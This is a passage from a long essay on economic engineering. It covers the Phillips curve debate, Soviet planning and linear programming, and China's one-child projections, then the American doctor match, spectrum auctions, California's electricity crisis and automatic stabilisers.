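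Some historians deny that the Phillips curve inspired the policy. Forder (2019), in *Nine views of the Phillips curve*, calls the usual story "entirely mythical". He argues that economists had known about the link between unemployment and wages long before 1958, and that practically nobody in the 1960s thought inflation could lower unemployment for long. Hoover points out that the 1962 report never mentions the curve, and thinks the policies of the 1960s would hardly have differed without it. Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged "myth" of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, replies that Forder relies too much on the qualifications that academics routinely put in their papers.

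The official models are the best evidence against Forder, since their equations did contain a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But Johnson's advisers blamed the inflation in 1969 on a wage-price spiral and did not say they had chosen to accept it. Policymakers probably wanted low unemployment anyway, and the models made the resulting inflation look small and fixed.

### Soviet planning and its balance sheets

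American officials adjusted total spending and left firms to decide what to make, whereas Soviet planners made many of those decisions too. For each important product, the state planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a material balance, a table with expected supplies (production, stocks and imports) on one side and expected uses on the other. If expected uses exceeded supplies, planners had to order more production or cut somebody's allocation.

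Producing more of one good upsets the balances for others. Suppose each tonne of steel takes 0.8 tonnes of coal, each tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, and the country wants 100 tonnes of each for other purposes. A planner who starts by ordering 100 tonnes of each and corrects the order every round gets these results.

| Round | Steel ordered | Steel needed | Coal ordered | Coal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
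| 1 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 110 | 118 | 180 | 188 |
| 3 | 118 | 118.8 | 188 | 194.4 |
| 4 | 118.8 | 119.4 | 194.4 | 195 |

A few rounds are enough to balance two products, but Gosplan had to balance many hundreds, largely by hand, and had time for only one or two rounds. It closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to use less material or by cutting deliveries to low-priority users, often the makers of consumer goods. A factory that received too little steel then delivered too little to its own customers. Managers responded by hoarding materials, which made the shortages worse.

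Soviet factory managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets, and planners had to set each target in some unit. When planners measured sheet glass in tonnes, factories made it too thick, and when they switched to square metres, factories made it so thin that it broke. Managers also hid how much their factories could produce, because a factory that beat its plan could expect a higher target the next year.

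In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, party leader of the Soviet region of Ryazan, promised to deliver three times as much meat to the state as the year before. The target covered only deliveries, not the size of the remaining herd, and the region met it by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals and by buying meat from its neighbours. Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour. Deliveries collapsed in 1960, and he killed himself.

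The Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had found a better way to do the planners' calculations in 1939, while advising a plywood trust on how to divide work among its machines. Suppose a workshop needs equal numbers of nuts and bolts. In an hour, machine A can make 40 nuts or 20 bolts, and machine B can make 30 of either. If each machine makes equal numbers of both, the workshop gets about 28 pairs an hour. If B makes only bolts, and A spends 50 minutes on nuts and 10 on bolts, it gets about 33.

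Kantorovich's method, which economists call linear programming, finds the best plan for any number of machines and products. It also gives each product a kind of price. In the workshop a bolt is worth two nuts, because making one on machine A means making two fewer nuts. Anyone who knows that ratio can see that B should make only bolts, without knowing anything else about the plan. Kantorovich thought planners could set such prices and leave many decisions to the factories. The idea was close to heresy in the Soviet Union, where official doctrine traced all value to labour. He later won a Nobel prize for the work.

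Linear programming could have solved the problem of coal and steel, but planners would still have lacked accurate figures for factory capacity where managers had reason to understate it. The method also assumes that doubling output takes double the inputs, which is false wherever larger plants produce more cheaply per unit. Efficiency gains could also conflict with other targets. When a Leningrad railway-carriage works used the method to cut sheet steel with less waste, it missed its target for scrap metal.

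Soviet computer scientists hoped that machines would supply better data. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, a group of them published the collection *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in October 1961, timed for a party congress. Victor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, then designed a national network to collect figures from factories and send plans back. He warned that planning would otherwise need the work of the whole Soviet population by 1980.

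In 1970 the Politburo approved only a much reduced version of the plan for a nationwide computer network. The finance minister opposed the full plan, Gosplan and the statistical office competed for control, and ministries preferred their own separate systems, which kept their figures from rivals. P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network* reproduces Gerovitch's description of proposals passing through a "maze of Party and government agencies." Yee (2017), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, quotes the historian Benjamin Peters as saying that the real story "has far less to do with the technology itself" than with institutions. That may understate the technical problem, since the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers in January 1970 and the United States had 62,500. But Peters also points out, according to MIT Press Bookstore's *How Not to Network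 a Nation*, that the successful American network relied on well-managed state subsidies.

Chile tried something similar on a smaller scale in 1971, when Salvador Allende's government hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run its newly nationalised factories. In Project Cybersyn, factories sent a few figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which flagged unusual ones. If a factory did not deal with the problem within a set time, the alert went to the next level up. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex machines to direct the few trucks still running. This tested the telex network well but hardly tested the control system. New East Digital Archive reports that Pinochet's coup cut the project short, and that surviving pictures of its futuristic control room still inspire advocates of digital socialism.

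Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, have argued since the early 1990s that modern computers can do what Gosplan could not. They are right about the balances, because most products use only a few others directly, and a computer can repeat the rounds in the table for millions of products. Finding the best plan is harder because, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi pointed out in 2012, the work grows much faster than the number of products. By the usual worst-case estimate, doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by about eleven. Faster machines and approximate answers can overcome part of that difficulty, but they cannot make a manager report honestly what his factory could produce or remove the incentive that led Larionov to slaughter the herd.

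Soviet output grew quickly in the 1950s and slowly by the 1980s, and the state collapsed in 1991. Planning was only one cause. The country had run out of peasants to move into factories, it spent heavily on its armed forces, the price of its oil exports fell sharply in 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms dismantled the old system before a new one was in place. Comparing the two Germanies avoids some of these complications, because they began with similar people and industries. By 1989 output per head in the East was probably little more than half the Western level, and perhaps much less. That gap is strong evidence against the Soviet system as a whole, but weak evidence against planning by optimisation, which Moscow never seriously tried.

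### Song Jian and the one-child policy

Song Jian was a Chinese missile scientist with Soviet training in cybernetics, the theory of controlling systems. *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, 2010) identifies his patron as Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has reconstructed how Song came to influence birth policy. *China Bound*, a summary of her work in the magazine Salvo, reports that in 1978 he met two Dutch researchers who had contributed to *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to forecast catastrophe unless the world limited its population.

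A model like Song's sorts people by age. For each year, it makes everyone a year older, subtracts expected deaths, and adds births based on the number of women of childbearing age and how many children they have. Song's group treated the number of children per woman as something the government could set, much as an engineer adjusts a missile's thrust. They looked for the setting that would bring China's population, then nearly a billion, down to what they considered its ideal size of 650 to 700 million within a century. At three children per woman, their model projected more than 4 billion people by 2080. At one child, it projected a peak of a little over 1 billion early in the 21st century, followed by a fall to below 400 million.

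The arithmetic is sound. About 2.1 children per woman replace a generation, so three children make each generation about 1.4 times as large as the last, and after four generations the population is about four times as large. The weak point is the assumption that women would keep having three children each for a hundred years. The average had fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s, while the government campaigned for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children.

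Marketplace (2010), drawing on Greenhalgh's book, says that Song "wowed" the audience at key meetings with his computer projections. His opponents had little to match them. At a conference in Chengdu in December 1979, Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at a provincial party school, argued for two widely spaced children per couple, partly because peasants depended on their children in old age. In September 1980 the party's Central Committee published an open letter asking its members to have only one child.

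Families reacted in ways the model left out. In 1983 officials carried out about 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. After widespread resistance, the government began letting many rural couples have a second child in 1984 if their first was a girl. Parents hid births, and once ultrasound scans became common, many aborted female fetuses. By the early 2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls. The government raised the limit to two children in 2016 and three in 2021, but this did not reverse the fall in births, and the population began to shrink in 2022.

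The Chinese government credits its birth policy with preventing 400 million births. That figure assumes that the trend of the 1950s and 1960s would otherwise have continued, and it counts the whole shortfall as prevented births. The sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Cai Yong object that most of the fall in fertility came before 1980. Thailand's fertility also fell, without compulsion, from more than five children per woman in 1970 to about two in 1990. *Ending an era of population control in China* questions whether China's size made it a special case, since its population history closely resembles Europe's.

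Daniel Goodkind, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, defends a figure in the hundreds of millions. He includes the effect of the 1970s campaign, which was also often coercive, and the children that the missing people would have had. So the two sides are partly measuring different things. China's birth restrictions since 1970 may well have had a very large effect overall, but moving from the existing campaign to a one-child limit, the step Song argued for, had a much smaller one.

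There is a separate dispute over whether Song's model drove the decision. The publisher's summary of Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (University of California Press) says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking. An essay in Law & Liberty credits the same group with the policy's numerical targets, and Greenhalgh's *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. But senior leaders such as Chen Yun and Chen Muhua were already pressing for one child per couple in 1979, and some provinces had started to reward parents who stopped at one. Liang, who had lost the argument in Chengdu, later wrote that the leaders had decided before Song became important.

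Greenhalgh's own *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) is compatible with both accounts. According to its summary, Song's work broke a political deadlock and let leaders adopt a strong policy, which suggests that many of them already wanted one. The projections probably mattered most in the choice between one child and two, because they made a harsh limit look mathematically necessary and Liang's milder plan look like wishful thinking.

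### Judging from famous failures

People remember these cases because they went badly, so they don't show how often steering by model fails. Suppose 100 governments rely on models and 20 of them fail badly, while 100 others rely on instinct and 40 do. Readers of a history that covered only the 20 failures with models could not tell that the models had halved the risk.

Governments have also caused disasters without models. Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and it owed more to enthusiasm and false harvest reports than to any calculation. In 1976–77 Indian officials sterilised about eight million people, often by force, to meet local quotas that did not come from a missile scientist's projections, as China's birth targets did. Dutch governments, by contrast, have run their budgets through the models of CPB, the national forecasting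 office, for decades without a well-known scandal.

A case history can still refute a general claim, and it can be good evidence of how a policy went wrong if its details distinguish one explanation from another. McCallum's figures do this for the Phillips curve, because even before the oil shocks the estimates had begun to drift in the direction Lucas predicted. Falling oil prices or a lack of computers can hardly explain the slaughter of the Ryazan herd. The Chinese evidence is more ambiguous, because poor families in India aborted girls too, without a one-child limit.

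The three governments also differed in how long they took to change course. American inflation began to climb in about 1965, and the Federal Reserve did not act firmly against it until 1979. By then Friedman and others had freely criticised the central bank for a decade, and voters had grown angry about prices. Chinese demographers formally petitioned their government to relax the one-child policy in 2004, after the birth rate had been below replacement for more than ten years. The government announced the end of the limit eleven years later.

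## Designed markets and automatic stabilisers: where economic engineering has worked

In the few years after Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, closed in 1991, American officials and hospital administrators hired economists to write the rules of particular markets. Several of those markets are still running, and they are some of the best evidence against the view that economies are too complex to engineer. The taxes and benefits that soften recessions are also strong evidence, although governments introduced most of them for other reasons.

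Alvin Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, compared market design to building suspension bridges. In the simplest theory of a bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams never bend. Real bridges have to withstand wind, water and soft soil, so engineers also use physical models and computers. Roth thought market designers needed the same mixture. They start from a simple theory, test rules on paid volunteers, and simulate them on a computer with real data. Then they launch the market and fix problems as they appear.

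### Matching doctors to hospitals

New American doctors start work as hospital residents. Hospitals once competed for good students by hiring them earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s they were appointing them two years before graduation. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold students' records until a set date. That stopped the race, but students then held on to one offer while hoping for a better one, and hospitals pressed them to decide. In the early 1950s the profession set up a clearinghouse. After interviewing each other, students and hospitals submit ranked lists, and the clearinghouse matches them.

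Suppose there are three students and three hospitals with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | City | Mercy | Valley |
| Bruno | Mercy | Valley | City |
| Chloe | City | Mercy | Valley |
| City | Bruno | Asha | Chloe |
| Mercy | Asha | Chloe | Bruno |
| Valley | Chloe | Bruno | Asha |

The method, called deferred acceptance, runs as follows when students apply:

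1. Asha and Chloe apply to City, and Bruno applies to Mercy. City prefers Asha, so it holds her application and rejects Chloe. Mercy holds Bruno's.
2. Chloe applies to Mercy, which prefers her to Bruno, so it holds her application and rejects his.
3. Bruno applies to Valley, which has no other applicant. Nobody has anywhere left to apply, so the matches become final: Asha goes to City, Chloe to Mercy and Bruno to Valley.

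This result is stable because no student and hospital would both rather have each other than their matches. Chloe would prefer City, but City prefers Asha. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that the method always gives a stable result in a simple market. If a student prefers some hospital to her match, she has already applied there, and it rejected her for someone it ranked higher. Stability matters because a student and a hospital who prefer each other can ignore the clearinghouse and make their own deal.

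Students also can't gain by lying about their preferences when they do the applying. The designers expected students to look for the best response to the rules, the kind of reaction that worried Lucas, so they chose rules that make telling the truth the best response.

If the hospitals make the offers instead, City asks Bruno, Mercy asks Asha and Valley asks Chloe. Each student accepts their only offer, so every hospital gets its first choice, while Bruno and Chloe get their last choices. The original clearinghouse worked this way, and by the mid-1990s students suspected that it favoured the hospitals. Its board hired Roth in 1995 to design a replacement.

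Roth already had evidence from Britain, where regions had tried different clearinghouses for new doctors. The two stable ones, in Edinburgh and Cardiff, lasted. Of six unstable ones, four closed, and the two that survived each served a single medical school. Newcastle's system multiplied the student's and hospital's rankings of each other and filled places starting with the lowest score. A student and hospital who ranked each other fourth scored 16, so they were matched after a pair in which one side ranked the other first and was ranked fifteenth in return, which scored 15.

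Newcastle and Edinburgh differed in other ways, so Roth and John Kagel compared their methods in a laboratory. Each market had six "firms" and six "workers", who earned $4 to $16 for a match but lost $1 or $2 if they made it early. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, the groups played fifteen more, some with Edinburgh's method and others with Newcastle's. Early deals became less common under Edinburgh's method but not under Newcastle's. The markets were tiny, but the groups differed only in the method they used.

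The real market also included couples, who made up about 1,000 of more than 20,000 applicants a year. A couple might want two jobs in Boston or, failing that, two in New York. If one of them loses a Boston job, the other gives theirs up too, and the hospital they leave may already have rejected someone it now wants. Roth had proved in 1984 that with couples a stable result may not exist. He and Elliott Peranson therefore wrote a program that repairs instabilities one at a time. When they tested it on lists from earlier years, it found a stable result every time.

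Changing whether hospitals or applicants make the offers turned out to affect only about 20 applicants a year. Roth and Peranson explain in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* that each applicant interviews at only a few hospitals, which leaves few alternative stable matches. They also simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences, to make sure that the finding did not result from people gaming the old system. In 1998 the clearinghouse switched to a program based on applications by students, and Aiden Singh reports in *Alvin Roth On Matching Markets, Economic Engineering* that the program is still in use.

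The match assigns residents to programs but does not set their pay. In 2002 a group of residents sued, claiming that the match held down their pay, and in 2004 Congress protected it by law. Muriel Niederle and Roth found that specialties with a match paid no less than those without one. This suggests that the match does not lower pay, though residents' pay could still be low for other reasons.

### Selling the airwaves

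Governments used to give away the right to broadcast on a radio frequency. Under a 1989 law, New Zealand began selling such rights by sealed tender. It used a second-price rule, under which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This encourages bidders to offer what a licence is worth to them. If a licence is worth $100 to a bidder and the best rival bids $60, any bid over $60 wins it for $60. Bidding less than $100 wouldn't lower the price but could lose the licence, and bidding more could mean paying more than it is worth.

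The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists sixteen bids for one lot. The highest was NZ$307,700, the second was NZ$45,000 and the lowest was zero. Under the second-price rule, the winner would owe the second-highest bid, about 15 per cent of its own. The economist John McMillan reported more extreme cases, including a firm that bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another that bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

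The theory was sound, since the licences went to the firms that valued them most. But a second-price auction guarantees a good price only if several bidders want the same licence, and the government had set no minimum price. Cave writes in a history of spectrum auctions that the design produced unexpectedly low prices where competition was weak but was otherwise considered a success. However, voters could see how much more the winners had been willing to pay, and New Zealand held its first open auction in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

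In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences to use the radio spectrum. Economists working for telephone companies proposed many of the rules. Their main concern was that licences can be worth more together. A company might value two neighbouring licences at $100 million each if it gets both, but at only $50 million each otherwise. If the FCC sold them one at a time, the company would not know how high to bid for the first. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee therefore proposed selling all the licences at once, in rounds, and keeping every one open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Bidders who sat out the early rounds could bid on fewer licences later, so they could not hide their intentions until the end.

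The FCC held its first spectrum auction in July 1994. By 2002 it had run more than two dozen, raising many billions of dollars, and had revised the rules several times. Some companies had threatened rivals by using the last three digits of six-digit bids to identify licences those rivals wanted, so in 1997 the FCC began allowing bids only in preset steps. It had also let some winners pay by instalments, but ended this after all the major bidders in one auction went bankrupt.

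### The incentive auction and the argument over technocrats

In 2016 and 2017 the FCC bought licences back from television stations and sold the frequencies to mobile companies. It started by offering stations a high price and lowered it in steps, and stations dropped out when the price fell too low for them.

Suppose the FCC needs two of four stations, which are worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $60 million to their owners, and lowers its price until only two remain. If each station has a different owner, the two most valuable drop out, the second of them at $30 million, and the other two receive $30 million each. Now suppose one company owns the two cheapest stations and withholds the $20 million one. The auction then ends when the most valuable station drops out at $60 million. The company sells one station for $60 million, a gain of $50 million, whereas selling both at $30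 million would have gained it $30 million. The government pays $120 million instead of $60 million, and a station worth $30 million goes off the air instead of one worth $20 million.

The real effect was smaller. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) estimates from simulations that withholding raised payments to stations by 13.5 to 42.4 per cent. An earlier version put the increase at 7 to 20.7 per cent, so the size depends heavily on how the researchers estimate what each station was worth to its owner. They still consider the auction valuable overall, according to a summary in Microeconomic Insights, and suggest ways for future designers to allow for joint ownership.

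Investment firms had bought stations before the auction, hoping to sell them to the government. Glen Weyl, an economist who himself designs markets, argued in a 2019 essay that experts in formal methods tend to build systems that outsiders cannot understand or correct. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in 2021 that the alternative to a formula is often the judgement of whoever is in charge, which can be more biased and harder to check.

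The history of the airwaves supports Alexander on this point. Until 1981 the FCC awarded licences through hearings, which attracted lobbying and caused long delays. Weyl is right that designers miss things, but a designer can use formal methods and still consult the public. While redesigning the match, Roth posted interim reports on the web and met student and hospital representatives, who accepted the result without much controversy. The researchers who measured the withholding of stations used simulations, much as the auction's designers would have.

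### California's electricity market

California opened a competitive wholesale electricity market in 1998 but kept retail prices fixed. It also stopped its utilities from signing long-term contracts, according to Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001), so they had to buy power at the daily market price and sell it at a set price. After two fairly smooth years, wholesale prices jumped in June 2000. By September the utilities were paying nearly three times what they could charge, according to NBER's *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms*.

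Severin Borenstein's *The Trouble With Electricity Markets* explains why these markets are so volatile. Customers hardly respond to price changes, power is very expensive to store, and no plant can produce more than its capacity. This gives sellers great power over prices on a hot day. Suppose a state needs 100 units of power and its plants can produce 102. A company with 10 units, each costing $40 an hour to run, makes a profit of $100 an hour when the price is $50. If it shuts down three of them, the state is one unit short, and the price might jump to a legal limit of $500. The company's other seven units then make a profit of $3,220 an hour. Fixed retail prices made this strategy more profitable because they gave households no reason to use less power when wholesale prices rose.

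Traders also exploited gaps in the rules. California capped the price of power from inside the state but treated some imports differently, so traders bought power there, sent it out of the state on paper and sold it back as an import above the cap. The state also paid companies to relieve overloaded lines, and traders collected these payments for schedules that did not reduce the load. Lawyers working for the energy company Enron described both schemes in memos that federal regulators published in 2002.

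Generators then became reluctant to sell to utilities that might not pay. Regulators raised retail prices by 40 per cent, but Pacific Gas & Electric filed for bankruptcy on 6 April 2001, according to Resources' *Drawing Lessons from the California Power Crisis*. The economist Paul Joskow blames the way California carried out its reforms, bad luck and a poor government response, rather than deregulation itself. California can still fairly be counted as a failure of economic engineering. Economists designed only parts of the market, as Roth points out, but politicians have a hand in every public design. The crisis also illustrates the theorem of the second best, because freeing wholesale prices while holding retail prices fixed was worse than leaving both alone.

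### What automatic stabilisers steady

Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that respond to the economy without any new decision. When people lose work, they pay less tax and some claim benefits. *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025) cites official estimates that stabilisers added about $1.1 trillion to American deficits in the fiscal years 2009 to 2012, equal to 7 per cent of one year's pre-crisis output.

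Automatic stabilisers protect household incomes well. Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) simulated job losses in all 27 European Union countries and found that taxes and benefits replaced about 44 per cent of the lost income, ranging from 17 per cent in Bulgaria to 61 per cent in Belgium. Lower taxes and social contributions supplied 70 per cent of this protection, though benefits supplied most of it for poor households. In Santens's example, a flat tax would offset only 12 cents of each lost dollar. The US Government Accountability Office's *Economic Downturns* (2025) cites an average offset of 60 per cent for income shocks in 23 mostly rich countries, with the United States near the middle.

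Stabilising the whole economy is a different problem from designing a market. McKay and Reis (2015), in *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, built a model with unemployment, savings and a central bank, then removed or reduced the stabilisers.

| Change in the model | Variance of output | Variance of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cut unemployment and poverty benefits by 80% | up 6% | down 1% |
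| Cut all stabilisers | down 2% | up 12% |
| Cut all stabilisers, with a central bank that barely responds to inflation | up 14% | no change |

Even very large benefit cuts had little effect on swings in output, because the central bank in the model was already doing most of the stabilising. A 6 per cent rise in variance makes the typical swing only about 3 per cent larger. When interest rates were stuck at zero, the stabilisers mattered more. In a simulated slump, cutting them made output fall by about another 1 per cent and consumption by another 2, and the consumption of poorer households fell by about 15 per cent instead of 10.

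McKay and Reis took unemployment as given, so benefits in their model could not save jobs by keeping up spending. Equitable Growth's *Designing effective automatic stabilisers of the business cycle* quotes their later conclusion that unemployment insurance has a substantial stabilising effect. Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared American counties in *The Importance of Unemployment Insurance as an Automatic Stabilizer*. Where benefits were one standard deviation more generous, a shock that would otherwise have eliminated 100 jobs eliminated about 93. Each dollar of benefits added about $1.90 to the local economy, although, as in the Kenyan cash trials, some of the money came from outside the area.

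Unemployment insurance also works through employers' reactions. American firms that lay off more workers pay higher insurance taxes, and *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer* (Duggan, Guo and Johnston, 2022) found that the average penalty reduced firms' adjustment to shocks by 9 per cent.

Dynan and Elmendorf propose a new stabiliser, in which the government would start monthly payments to households once unemployment had risen half a point in three months. The payments would equal 1 per cent of output for each point of extra unemployment, and stop when unemployment fell below 5 per cent. Each extra point of unemployment goes with a fall in output of about 2 per cent, so the payments would offset roughly half the fall. Apart from the sudden stop at 5 per cent, this is close to what Phillips recommended, a moderate correction with a short delay.

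In their simulations, the scheme would have lowered unemployment faster after 2008 and produced much less inflation after the pandemic than the spending Congress chose. They warn that the results are uncertain, and that under other assumptions about how much the economy could produce, the scheme would have made little difference to inflation. It would have been slower than Congress in March 2020, when it was clear that businesses were closing well before the closures appeared in the figures. It would also send out money after an oil shock that raised unemployment, when extra spending would add to inflation.

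### The five conditions again

None of these systems meets all five conditions that an elevator brake relies on.

| Condition | Doctor match | US spectrum auctions | California's market | Automatic stabilisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe state exists | Yes, the old program | Yes, an unsold licence can wait | No, the lights go out | Yes, while the government can borrow |
| The load does not react | It reacts, but honestly | It reacts, sometimes against the rules' purpose | It reacts by withholding power | It reacts moderately |
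| Quick action of known force | Yes | Mostly | No, retail prices could not move | Quick, with roughly known force |
| A fault stays in one place | Mostly | Mostly | No, it bankrupted a utility | No, everyone shares one budget |
| Engineers can test it | Yes | Partly | Hardly | Only on past recessions and in models |

People react to the rules in all four cases, but California failed because of what its rules rewarded. Students serve their own interests by submitting honest lists, and deposit insurance leaves small savers no reason to run. California's rules let companies profit by creating shortages, just as gates on money market funds rewarded investors for leaving first. Auctions fall in between, but there is time to fix a badly designed auction, while electricity must be supplied continuously. Stabilisers change behaviour too, since Dynan and Elmendorf cite evidence that the larger unemployment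 benefits of the pandemic raised unemployment, but most people who lose a job lose more income than the benefit replaces.

### Designing when the conditions do not hold

In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper described a method for such cases, which he called piecemeal engineering. The piecemeal engineer tackles the worst problems one at a time, compares the results with what he expected, and watches for side effects. Popper's examples included unemployment insurance and budgeting against depressions. He thought that if one of these went wrong, the damage would be limited and people could tell what caused it. He opposed utopian engineering, which remakes a whole society from a blueprint. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can learn which change did the harm.

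In a 2017 lecture, "The Economist as Plumber", Esther Duflo, an economist known for field trials, added a more practical role to Roth's engineer. The engineer has a theory that covers most of the problem, while the plumber has to settle many details on which theory gives little guidance. The plumber makes a reasonable guess, installs the policy, watches for problems and adjusts it. Duflo and her colleagues had found how much such details matter in Tangier, where poor households could get an interest-free loan for a water connection. When a team visited households to explain the offer and help with the paperwork, 69 per cent signed up, compared with 10 per cent of households that did not get this help.

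Small steps don't suit every reform. They can miss economy-wide effects, as the cash trials did, and a half-finished change can be dangerous. California could have freed wholesale prices safely only if it had also let retail prices move or let its utilities buy in advance. A piecemeal engineer therefore has to choose pieces that can work on their own, and can start by following Herbert Simon's advice to look for nearly separate parts.
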